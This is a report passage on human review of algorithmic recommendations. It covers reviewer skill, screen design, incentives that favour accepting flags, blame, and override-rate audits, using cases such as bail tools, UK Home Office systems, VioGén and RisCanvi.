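The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information it had in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used the other information in the file. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct. In a survey, the less skilled judges placed more importance on race, while the more skilled judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

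Private information, meaning facts the reviewer has and the software lacks, therefore helps only if it bears on the outcome. The screeners in Allegheny County and the teams in Colorado knew about the new allegation, which was plainly relevant and missing from at least the Colorado score. A benefits caseworker can obtain a relevant fact by phoning the cleaner's employer, but may only add noise by distrusting a claimant who changes address often.

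To be useful, overrides also need to be consistent. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for other defendants, who had no connection to the crime. The more skilled judges showed no detectable change. A targeting analyst who has just let a rocket launcher escape might similarly accept weaker evidence for striking the next shed.

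The case for feedback is less direct, because none of these studies varied how much officials learned about their results. Judges with more years of experience were not significantly more skilled, as one would expect if experience taught them little about their errors. A bail judge can never learn whether a detained person would have behaved well. When a released person is arrested again, the new case generally goes to a different judge. The only failures judges hear about are releases that went badly, which may push them towards detention.

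An organisation could try to identify its better reviewers and learn from them, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But this takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably rate individual judges even with an average of about 600 cases each, and a ranking of caseworkers based on a few dozen overrides will mostly reflect luck.

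## Designing the review of a single case

An organisation can decide what all its reviewers see, in what order they see it, and what happens when they object, even though it may not be able to tell whether a reviewer is skilled or lucky.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer is effective only if four conditions hold. Causal power means that some action open to the reviewer would change the outcome. Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the case to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this ability, and so can a job too dull to hold anyone's attention. Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to prevent harm and has no conflicting interest.

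All four are matters of degree, but plenty of one cannot make up for the absence of another. A caseworker with perfect information cannot change the outcome if the letter goes out whatever he clicks. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a crash, than those who had one. These findings concern feelings, not the number of errors caught, but someone who expects to make no difference has little reason to look closely.

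Gaube and colleagues turned the conditions into practical preconditions. The right information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able and willing to act. A suitable action must also be feasible. The cleaner's case can go wrong at any of these points. The payroll record may lack the period that each payment covers, or show it on a page the caseworker never opens. He may understand the record but have no permission to stop the letter, or no time to ring the employer. Training would help only if he sees the period but does not realise that February's wages arrived in March.

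### Judging before seeing the recommendation

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns that a score can shift a reviewer's effort from assessing the evidence to confirming the score. An obvious precaution is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the score.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think, which they called cognitive forcing. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to ask for the suggestion.

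| Share picking the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them more than three times as likely to succeed when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that participants also lost some of the benefit of the AI's correct suggestions. That trade is worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than ignoring a right one.

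The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the design they were using. An agency that picks the design its staff prefer may therefore choose badly.

Reviewers who form their own view first can still be influenced by the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with their estimates after AI advice. On average, the aided estimates lay about halfway between the expert's own and the AI's, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if the AI is as good as the expert. If an agency records reviewers' first views, it can at least find out how often they abandoned them and whether they were right to.

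Hiding the score achieves little if caseworkers know that their queue contains only flagged claims. The agency can mix in the random sample of unflagged claims that it needs anyway, so that a claim's presence in the queue no longer reveals the system's recommendation. On the targeting staff, the analyst could describe what the images of the shed show before the system displays its label, "vehicle depot".

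### Which records to show

Reviewers often spend most of their time finding the relevant page. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested a tool that finds it for them in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Los Angeles court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request for judgment against a debtor, who has usually not responded, and the files average 55 pages. The tool uses a language model to recommend a finding on each legal requirement and supports it with quotations and tables from the filed documents. The reviewer can open the original page.

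The experiment randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. Those with it judged the average requirement correctly about 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 per cent less time. The gains were largest for facts that were hard to find in the file, such as the balance owed, where errors fell by 62 per cent. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some on points that unaided students judged correctly.

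*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that this kind of saving is usually an illusion. To find an error in an AI's analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, which takes the time that the AI was meant to save. The court experiment shows that this is not always true, because a person can check a quoted date much faster than they can find it. The argument is stronger for summaries and judgments. *Fault Lines* (2026) reports an interview about a British social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got something completely different. She caught the mistake because she read the result. Citations show where the statements in a summary came from, but they do not show which facts it left out.

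The screen therefore needs a place for contrary evidence, and a fixed rule rather than the model should determine what appears there. For an income mismatch, the screen could always show the months on either side and the period each payment covers. For the shed, it could show the date of the latest image and any report of civilian use. It should also distinguish "no such report found" from "nobody has looked".

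Review may cost less when the system names a specific discrepancy than when it gives a general risk score. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on American food-benefit claims. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags for particular discrepancies. This result depends on the assumptions that 80 per cent of flags are right and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag but ten for each part of a case searched without one. In the combined design, reviewers check only the flagged discrepancies in a flagged case, so any error the AI missed there goes uncorrected. The AI also cannot flag income from a job that the claimant never disclosed.

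### Confidence figures and explanations

Designers often hope explanations will help people spot bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with about 100 people per design, who judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases or reasons written by an expert.

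The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time with an explanation of the AI's answer and 89 per cent with the confidence figure alone. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so on the beer reviews and the admission test they did worse when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. In another design, the AI gave arguments for its two most likely answers when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often, but their final answers were no more accurate, since they could doubt the advice without knowing the right answer.

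Current language models can write far more fluent reasons than those crude explanations, and these may be even more persuasive. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they helped people verify the answer, rather than describing how the AI reached it. Links to the records are therefore a better use of the screen than a paragraph of reasons.

A confidence figure helps only if it reflects how often the system is wrong. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers had to correct their review-sorting model's figures before showing them. The benefits agency's scores are not probabilities, so its screen could replace "83 out of 100" with a statement that about 40 in 100 flagged claims turn out to be overpaid. The screen could also withhold this figure until the caseworker has recorded his own view.

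### Time and training

Law students who prepared the correct answers for the court experiment took an average of 14.1 minutes per case, compared with four minutes for the court. Among 92 cases in which a creditor had requested judgment, the court rejected none for failing the requirements studied, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Lack of time is a likely cause of the missed defects, but the students also had a detailed checklist that the court did not use, which may explain why they found more.

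Caseworkers need enough time for difficult claims as well as a generous average time per claim. In the experiment, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied after ten minutes. If an agency handled suspensions this way, people's payments would stop because a review took too long. An unfinished claim should stay open while payments continue, and a caseworker should be able to set a difficult claim aside without falling behind a daily target.

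Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes people to the system's errors before they have to catch them in real work, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also calls for practice on cases where the system is known to be wrong. The evidence that such training works is mixed. Explaining errors beforehand led Skitka's students to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. Both groups in the court experiment practised on acceptable and unacceptable cases, so the results do not show how much the practice helped.

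The benefits agency could build its training from past claims whose facts a tribunal has established. Trainees should see correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, or they may simply learn to object. They should also see overpayments that the system missed, and learn the correct answer after each case.

### A second person who works independently

Besides a separate source, a second reviewer needs to work without seeing the first one's conclusion. Real independence produces real disagreement. In the court study, pairs of trained students working from the same guidelines agreed on the balance owed in 92 per cent of cases. But nearly all the cases met that requirement, so they would have agreed about 84 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

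κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.84) = 0.5

The students therefore reached only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. To deal with this, Worledge and colleagues obtained a third independent reading and took the majority view. A benefits agency can do the same when its two readers differ.

Two reviewers may also leave the work to each other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system that had two designated overseers with unclear roles. Theirs was a planning exercise, so the risk is plausible but was not measured. Each reviewer needs a defined task. Some laws require two people for certain decisions, but elsewhere an organisation can reserve a second review for actions that are hard to undo.

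### What a rejection triggers

Reviewers may accept a recommendation they doubt if rejecting it means writing a report. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely when reviewers fear they could not justify the override. The agency can still collect reasons if it asks reviewers for the same short entry whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

A rejection should immediately cancel the proposed action and be reported to someone who can correct the cause of the rejection. If ten caseworkers select "wages paid late" in a week, the owner of the payroll data should receive a request to add pay periods. Yorke recommends that public bodies record what triggers action, which in this example is ten caseworkers selecting the same reason in a week.

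### How people experience the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks. Two studies led from Saarland University in Germany examined actual oversight work, but neither measured how many errors people caught.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 experienced graders in four groups. Each grader had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, then decided this was hopeless. They described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards they preferred to focus on extreme marks, unusual answers or students who had narrowly failed. Some also chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which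 is a poor way to find errors.

The groups then designed screens on paper. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each answer because it drew them back into grading. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. The researchers derived 12 design considerations from the workshops, including making the reviewer's role clear, showing the effect of interventions and keeping the workload manageable.

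These graders disliked having to do the task again, which judging first requires. Their complaint is reasonable at 15 seconds per answer, and the remedy is to give them fewer answers to grade. Removing the "accept" button suits people who monitor a system that acts by itself, but not the benefits agency, where a caseworker must approve each suspension.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors found the workload manageable but repetitive, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

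In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another and message students. They also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers used those comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors valued filtering and sharing most. Their ratings of how well they understood and mastered the task rose in all but one case, though they used the new screen for only about three weeks. They still doubted that their work had any effect, since the assistant's instructions had changed only once.

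The tutors also had no agreed standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The study concludes that somebody in charge has to decide what the system should do, because an interface can only display a standard that already exists. The benefits agency would need a written rule on late wages before it could judge whether a caseworker had handled the cleaner's claim correctly.

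### One screen, designed badly and well

On the badly designed screen, the caseworker first sees "83: high risk" in red. Below it are the declared income, the payroll total for March and the explanation "Payroll income is twice the declared amount." The explanation is true but suggests the wrong conclusion. The draft suspension letter is already open above a large "Accept" button, while "Reject" opens a long form that goes to his supervisor. He clicks "Accept" after 90 seconds.

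The better screen first shows the declared income for January to March beside every payroll payment, with each payment's date, source and the period it covers. It leaves out the score and the letter at this stage. The caseworker chooses "overpaid", "in order" or "cannot tell", and marks the record he based his choice on. The cleaner's records show no wages in February and two payments in March, one of them for February's work, so the caseworker chooses "in order".

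The system shows its recommendation only at this point, along with the figures behind it, how often similar scores have proved right, and the evidence against it. He keeps his view and selects "wages paid late". The system cancels the letter, and the reason goes to the owner of the payroll data. If he had wanted to suspend payment, he would have contacted the employer first. A second caseworker would then have read the records without seeing the score or his conclusion.

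The table shows how much time review takes. Chohlas-Wood reports that experienced caseworkers in one American state took under five minutes to check income alone, and that a broader check would take about 7.5 minutes. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Minutes | Share of flagged claims | Average minutes per flagged claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read the income records and record a view | 5 | 100% | 5 |
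| See the recommendation, decide and select a reason | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Go back to the employer or other original sources | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Independent second reading before a suspension | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Total | | | 42 |

The better design takes 42 minutes per flagged claim instead of 1.5. The cleaner's claim takes only eight minutes, because the records are enough to decide it. Reviewers spend most of the extra time on enquiries that on-screen information can't replace.

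Reviewing 200 flagged claims a day would take 140 of the 160 hours that the agency's 20 caseworkers work each day. In the other 20 hours, they could review up to 150 unflagged claims mixed into the queue, if they could settle each one from the records in eight minutes. With only 15 caseworkers, the agency could review 171 flagged claims a day and no unflagged ones.

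## Authority, blame and lost expertise in the organisation

A well-designed screen and enough time can help a caseworker see that the recommendation to suspend the cleaner's payments is wrong because her wages arrived late. He may still accept it, depending largely on how his organisation treats people who object.

### Why agreeing is often the safer choice

A caseworker can accept the system's flag with one click, and if the decision turns out to be wrong, he can say that he followed the system. Rejecting the flag usually takes longer and requires an explanation, which is hard to write if the system gave no reason for it. If the claimant was in fact overpaid, the file identifies the caseworker who let her keep the money.

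A variant of the threshold formula describes the caseworker's own interests. Let q be the probability, in his judgment, that the recommendation is wrong. Let E be the extra effort of rejecting it, R the trouble he expects if he rejects a correct recommendation, and A the trouble he expects if he accepts a wrong one. Rejecting is in his interest only if

q × A > E + (1 − q) × R

Suppose the caseworker measures trouble in minutes. Rejecting a recommendation takes him 15 minutes longer than accepting it, and a mistaken rejection means an hour with his supervisor. A mistaken acceptance would take up two hours, but only one in ten ever comes back to him, so A, the expected trouble from a mistaken acceptance, is 12 minutes. Even if he is certain that the recommendation is wrong, rejecting it takes 15 extra minutes and saves him an average of 12, so a caseworker who considered only his own convenience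 would approve everything, however capable he was.

Most caseworkers also care about claimants, which the formula leaves out. But training only makes a caseworker's estimate of q more accurate. If the other terms stay the same, he may recognise more errors without stopping more of them.

Reviewers are under pressure to avoid the mistakes they will hear about or have to answer for. Bail judges hear only about the releases that went badly, so the cautious choice for them is detention, even when a tool recommends release. A targeting analyst who rejects a target that turns out to be a real rocket launcher may have to explain the next attack from it, while survivors of a mistaken strike are unlikely to know that the analyst exists.

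### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to immigration records, recommends the next action for staff to consider, and lists the results in order of priority. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom-of-information requests about the tool. *Automating the hostile environment*, based on the documents the group obtained, reported that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An official who accepts too hastily therefore has less time to correct the mistake, though the shorter period does not in itself make accepting more attractive.

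*Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's defence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information, issued the notice in a dispute over how much material the ministry had to release. The Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official must still enter it in the main casework system. The ministry also said it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year.

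These are real safeguards. The second entry means accepting a recommendation also takes some effort, and gives the official another chance to reconsider. But none of them contradicts what Privacy International reported. Officials with a backlog have a reason to prefer the quicker choice even if nobody counts their acceptances. The ICO accepted the ministry's description of the tool, but it was ruling on secrecy and did not test whether officials catch wrong recommendations. Neither account gives an override rate, so the evidence shows that officials have an incentive to agree but not what effect it has on their decisions.

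The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. The Home Office said IPIC only suggests which case to work on next and plays no part in setting bail conditions, but Privacy International found training materials that refer to recommendations on bail conditions and deportations. Outsiders still cannot settle the question. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) called the tool opaque and said officials routinely cite national security when they refuse to release information about immigration systems.

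### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who accepts a recommendation is normally protected from blame, but may lose that protection if the recommendation is bad and leads to a disaster. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and found that public accounts turned attention away from the automation and the people who controlled it, and towards the operators on the spot, who had limited knowledge and control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted in MIT Technology Review).

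One of the accidents is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots could officially have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI, using the example of a nurse blamed for not noticing that a medical chatbot recommended an unsafe drug. The benefits agency could blame its caseworker in the same way. Its system correctly found that payroll income was twice the declared amount, so officially only the caseworker made a mistake.

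Elish's cases are interpretations of selected accidents, so they cannot show how often operators end up in a moral crumple zone. Such an operator may also have made a serious mistake. The blame is unfair when an inquiry stops at that mistake and never examines the role of people who could have prevented it more easily, such as whoever left pay periods out of the data.

Fear of this blame does not necessarily make reviewers object more, because they face the drawbacks of objecting every time they do it but are blamed only after a failure that outsiders notice. A reviewer who cannot tell which recommendation is dangerous can avoid the blame only by rejecting them all.

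Reviewers may also feel less responsible than outsiders think they are. In the drone experiment *Don't blame me*, an AI system narrowed participants' possible interventions to six, four, two or one. Those left without a meaningful choice felt less connected to a crash, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. Feeling less responsible matters for errors as well as for fairness, since Skitka's participants made more mistakes when they felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for part of their task.

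Narrowing the options can still be worthwhile. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they had to choose from a set that the system proposed. An agency that does this should let reviewers reject the whole set. Otherwise, reviewers become more accurate on ordinary cases but lose the power to prevent a wrong decision when every option is wrong.

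Clyde (2021) concludes in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that the people with power over a system should be accountable for it. Clyde's example is content moderation on social networks. Software flags posts that look suspicious and removes some of them immediately. Moderators see only the remaining flagged posts and classify them under strict instructions. They are responsible for the result but have no say in the policy, much like a caseworker when other people set the queue, threshold and options.

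### Efficiency, and oversight in name only

Agreeing can become a habit even when nobody pressures the reviewer. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that agencies wrongly assume that a person who is present is exercising judgment. Spatola reports experiments in which people came to rely more on AI that gave direct answers than on AI that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

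In an agency, production targets and approval from superiors would strengthen the habit of relying on the system. This reliance is reasonable from the official's point of view, because the system is usually right and questioning it slows the work. A short trial before adoption may measure the savings, which appear in the first month's figures, but miss the loss of vigilance because it shows only when the system fails. Spatola's article does not give the size of the effects in the experiments it summarises, and those experiments did not follow officials at work, so it is uncertain how quickly officials in a benefits office would become less vigilant.

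Some organisations may be content with a reviewer who changes nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. It traces the word "loop" to control engineering, where a machine's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back. Decisions about people usually have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing them without expecting them to act. An agency can truthfully use the phrase in this sense while the public takes it to mean control.

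Organisations can benefit legally from this ambiguity. Important protections in European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to include a person without saying what that person does. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues also draw on Green's argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

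Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies as evidence that adding a person does not reliably help. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and in cases where the AI was better than the person. Wilson and colleagues go too far in inferring that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. People working with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would unaided, and a better model can improve their combined results even as the gap between those results and the AI's own widens.

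They advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. If the person has no evident effect, they regard the claim as probable humanwashing. Their paper analyses language and does not measure how common the practice is. Some organisations may describe their oversight vaguely because they have never examined it, rather than because they want to mislead anyone.

### What happens to skill and informal knowledge

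An organisation can gradually lose the ability to check its software as experienced staff leave and the remaining jobs change. Researchers have begun to document parts of this process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* cites a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with developers who oversee software agents, both of which discuss how such work erodes people's mastery and autonomy.

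When the British Home Office replaced its border watch-list platform with a system called Helios on 2 October 2024, it removed the dedicated team that had corrected wrong records in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and staff had no dedicated way to report an error. Staff were also instructed to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

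The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that staff sent 87 requests in the first ten days to the old team, which could no longer act on them. People faced wrongful detention for extra checks at the border. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, roughly five times as many per day as in the first ten days, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The increase may reflect errors that accumulated in the meantime, but the Home Office also admitted that some staff had not known how to report errors.

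The Helios case concerns lost authority more than lost skill, because the old team still knew how to correct a record. The loss of skill across a whole profession is so far mainly a prediction. Juniors in a large benefits office or targeting staff used to start with routine work, such as matching payroll records or copying coordinates from reports, and learned to notice an odd case by seeing hundreds of ordinary ones. Software takes over these tasks first, so new reviewers may start by judging recommendations about work they have never done.

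Suppose a tenth of the agency's 20 experienced caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with the score. After five years, about 12 of the original group remain, and after ten years about seven. The monthly report may show no decline, because the replacements clear the queue just as quickly.

However, the study of bail judges found that long service does not guarantee skill. A trainee who practises on closed claims and sees the right answer each time may learn more than a colleague who works for ten years without finding out which decisions were wrong. The agency needs to preserve practice with feedback, which the old routine work did not always provide.

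An organisation with fewer staff is also less able to work without the system. If the benefits agency had to turn its system off, its 20 caseworkers could fully check 160 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, with no score to help them choose which ones. A director who learns of a serious fault may keep the system running because the agency cannot do the work without it.

### Fewer people who might refuse

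A large staff contains many people who might refuse an order, object to a policy or report wrongdoing. Suppose each person who knows about an unlawful practice has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 86 per cent with 2,000 people and 2 per cent with 20. A leader can also choose 20 loyal people, or replace them if they refuse, far more easily than 2,000.

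This prediction is based on arithmetic, and its assumptions are doubtful. Most members of a large staff see only a small part of the work, and people who know that many others have seen the same thing may leave it to others to speak up. Twenty people who see the whole process may realise much sooner that something is wrong. Rank matters as well as numbers, and some American commanders did object to cuts in civilian protection.

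Not all resistance is admirable. Staff at Boston's housing authority used their discretion to obstruct racial integration, and a smaller staff with uniform software would have found that harder. But a government that automates clerical work to work faster also removes people whose cooperation it once needed. Their ability to refuse was a check on the government, and it may be lost without anyone deciding that it was unnecessary. Courts, legislatures and inspectors can replace some of that check, but they usually depend on insiders to tell them where to look.

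### Better records and more time for hard cases

Automation can also make an organisation easier to hold to account. Software can record every score, setting and decision, whereas a clerk's private habits leave few traces. Such records made it possible to study ICE's detention tool and the wrong scores in Allegheny County. The Helios reporting system likewise made it possible to count thousands of errors.

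A system keeps only what its designers chose to record. Lawyers for people affected by IPIC told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, and that Home Office records lack detail when the tool is used. Such a log shows that an official clicked "Accept" but not why, so the affected person has no reasoning to challenge.

The other promise is that software frees staff for difficult work. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC lets staff spend time on casework instead of searching for the next record to consider, though the notice gives no figures. The experiment with court files offers better evidence, since the tool saved law students time and made them more accurate. Managers decide whether officials keep the time they save. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* cites research in which AI made people's remaining work denser and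 more intense, although they had expected it to reduce their workload.

### Making it safe to object

If the agency requires the caseworker to give the same short statement of reasons for accepting and rejecting, E falls to zero. He would still reject only recommendations that he thought more than 83 per cent likely to be wrong, because a mistaken rejection means an hour with his supervisor, while a mistaken acceptance takes up an average of 12 minutes of his time. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed overpayment, the agency should want him to reject any recommendation more than 10 per cent likely to be wrong. He would do so only if the hour with his supervisor shrank to little more than a minute, so in practice the agency has to stop penalising honest overrides.

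The agency could instead punish caseworkers more heavily for accepting bad recommendations, but then they might reject good ones to protect themselves. Making pilots more accountable did not reliably improve their performance. The agency can still look for patterns in each caseworker's decisions. A caseworker whose overrides regularly prove wrong needs retraining, and so does one who accepts everything. Someone other than the manager responsible for the daily totals should make that assessment.

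Reasons for accepting a system's recommendation should name the record that supports the decision, since "agree with system" would otherwise soon become the standard entry. Naming the record also gives the claimant something specific to dispute on appeal.

Protected time means hours that managers cannot use to clear a backlog. In the better design, the benefits agency could use ten of its 20 spare hours a day for experienced caseworkers to supervise juniors, who would work ten claims a day from the original sources without seeing a score. The other ten hours would still cover about 75 unflagged claims. The supervised work would maintain the skills the agency would need if the system failed. Spatola also recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after they have used it for some time.

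Reviewers also need a way to stop more than a single case. The agency could let any caseworker hold a letter, and let any three caseworkers who report the same fault in a day suspend the rule that caused it. Payments would continue during the suspension, and the rule's owner would have two days to fix the rule or order its restart in writing. On the targeting staff, a similar report would remove every target that relied on the suspect source until an intelligence officer had checked the source.

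A reviewer whose superiors ignore such a report needs someone outside the chain of command to turn to, such as an auditor or inspector general with access to the files. In the military, that person must have clearance to see the files, or the reviewer may have to choose between staying silent and breaking secrecy law. The outside office should be able to keep the reviewer's name confidential and to reverse a dismissal or transfer made in retaliation. On a staff of 20, managers can often guess who complained, so confidentiality alone gives little protection.

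## Testing whether the review works

Reviewers who are free to object may still miss errors, and the organisation's ordinary records will not show how many they miss. An auditor usually starts with the override rate.

### Interpreting the override rate

A low override rate may mean that the system is nearly always right, or that reviewers approve whatever it proposes. To tell which, the auditor needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot have stopped more errors than the number of recommendations they rejected, so

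catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 2 per cent, they catch at most 40 per cent of the errors, and only if every override is correct. If half of the overrides reject sound recommendations, they catch only 20 per cent. But if 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, reviewers who override 2 per cent could be catching every error.

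In the benefits agency's sample, 60 per cent of flags were wrong. Caseworkers overrode 40 per cent of all flags, so they could have caught at most two-thirds of the wrong ones, but they caught only half.

### Polish job centres

According to GISWatch, Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. About a third were placed in the lowest profile, which excluded them from most programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed the computer's choice in 0.58 per cent of cases. If 5 per cent of profiles were wrong, these changes corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which suggests that many of them knew how to do it but rarely did.

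Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded it. They also had little time, as the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

However, the override rate missed much of the judgment that counsellors exercised. They asked open questions and then ticked the closest answer on a list that the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. A counsellor might also make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the score. To detect this, an auditor would have to sit in on interviews and compare what people said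 with what counsellors entered.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the separate ground that the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data the system could use. The government then abolished it.

### Domestic-violence scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be harmed again. The score determines how much protection she receives. Officers reportedly keep the automatic score in about 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives this figure. Spanish officials also gave it in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carried New York Times reporting. But AlgorithmWatch's *In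 Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, so the later sources may be repeating an old measurement. An auditor should ask for the rate in each year.

According to a summary of the Eticas audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the software's score in 5 per cent of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. The audit's sample was not representative, but other auditors could also compare override rates by workload. If reviewers override the software less on busy days than on quiet ones, and the cases are similar, the software's accuracy cannot explain the difference.

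About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those at low risk, reported further harm. A judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom the system had assessed found that 55 had received one of these two ratings. These figures show that women with low scores can still be in danger, but they do not measure how often officers catch scores that are too low, because the police may have had no sign of greater danger at the time. Where officers raised a score, protection may also have prevented harm, which would make the override look unnecessary. To judge the officers, an auditor has to examine the files as they stood at the time of the assessment and look for warnings that should have changed the score.

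### Prison scores in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves or others, or break the terms of leave. Staff enter the data, and about 100 "validators" confirm or change the resulting risk level. An official told AlgorithmWatch that validators agreed with the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Telos, citing the newspaper La Vanguardia, reported that staff had contradicted the algorithm in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses.

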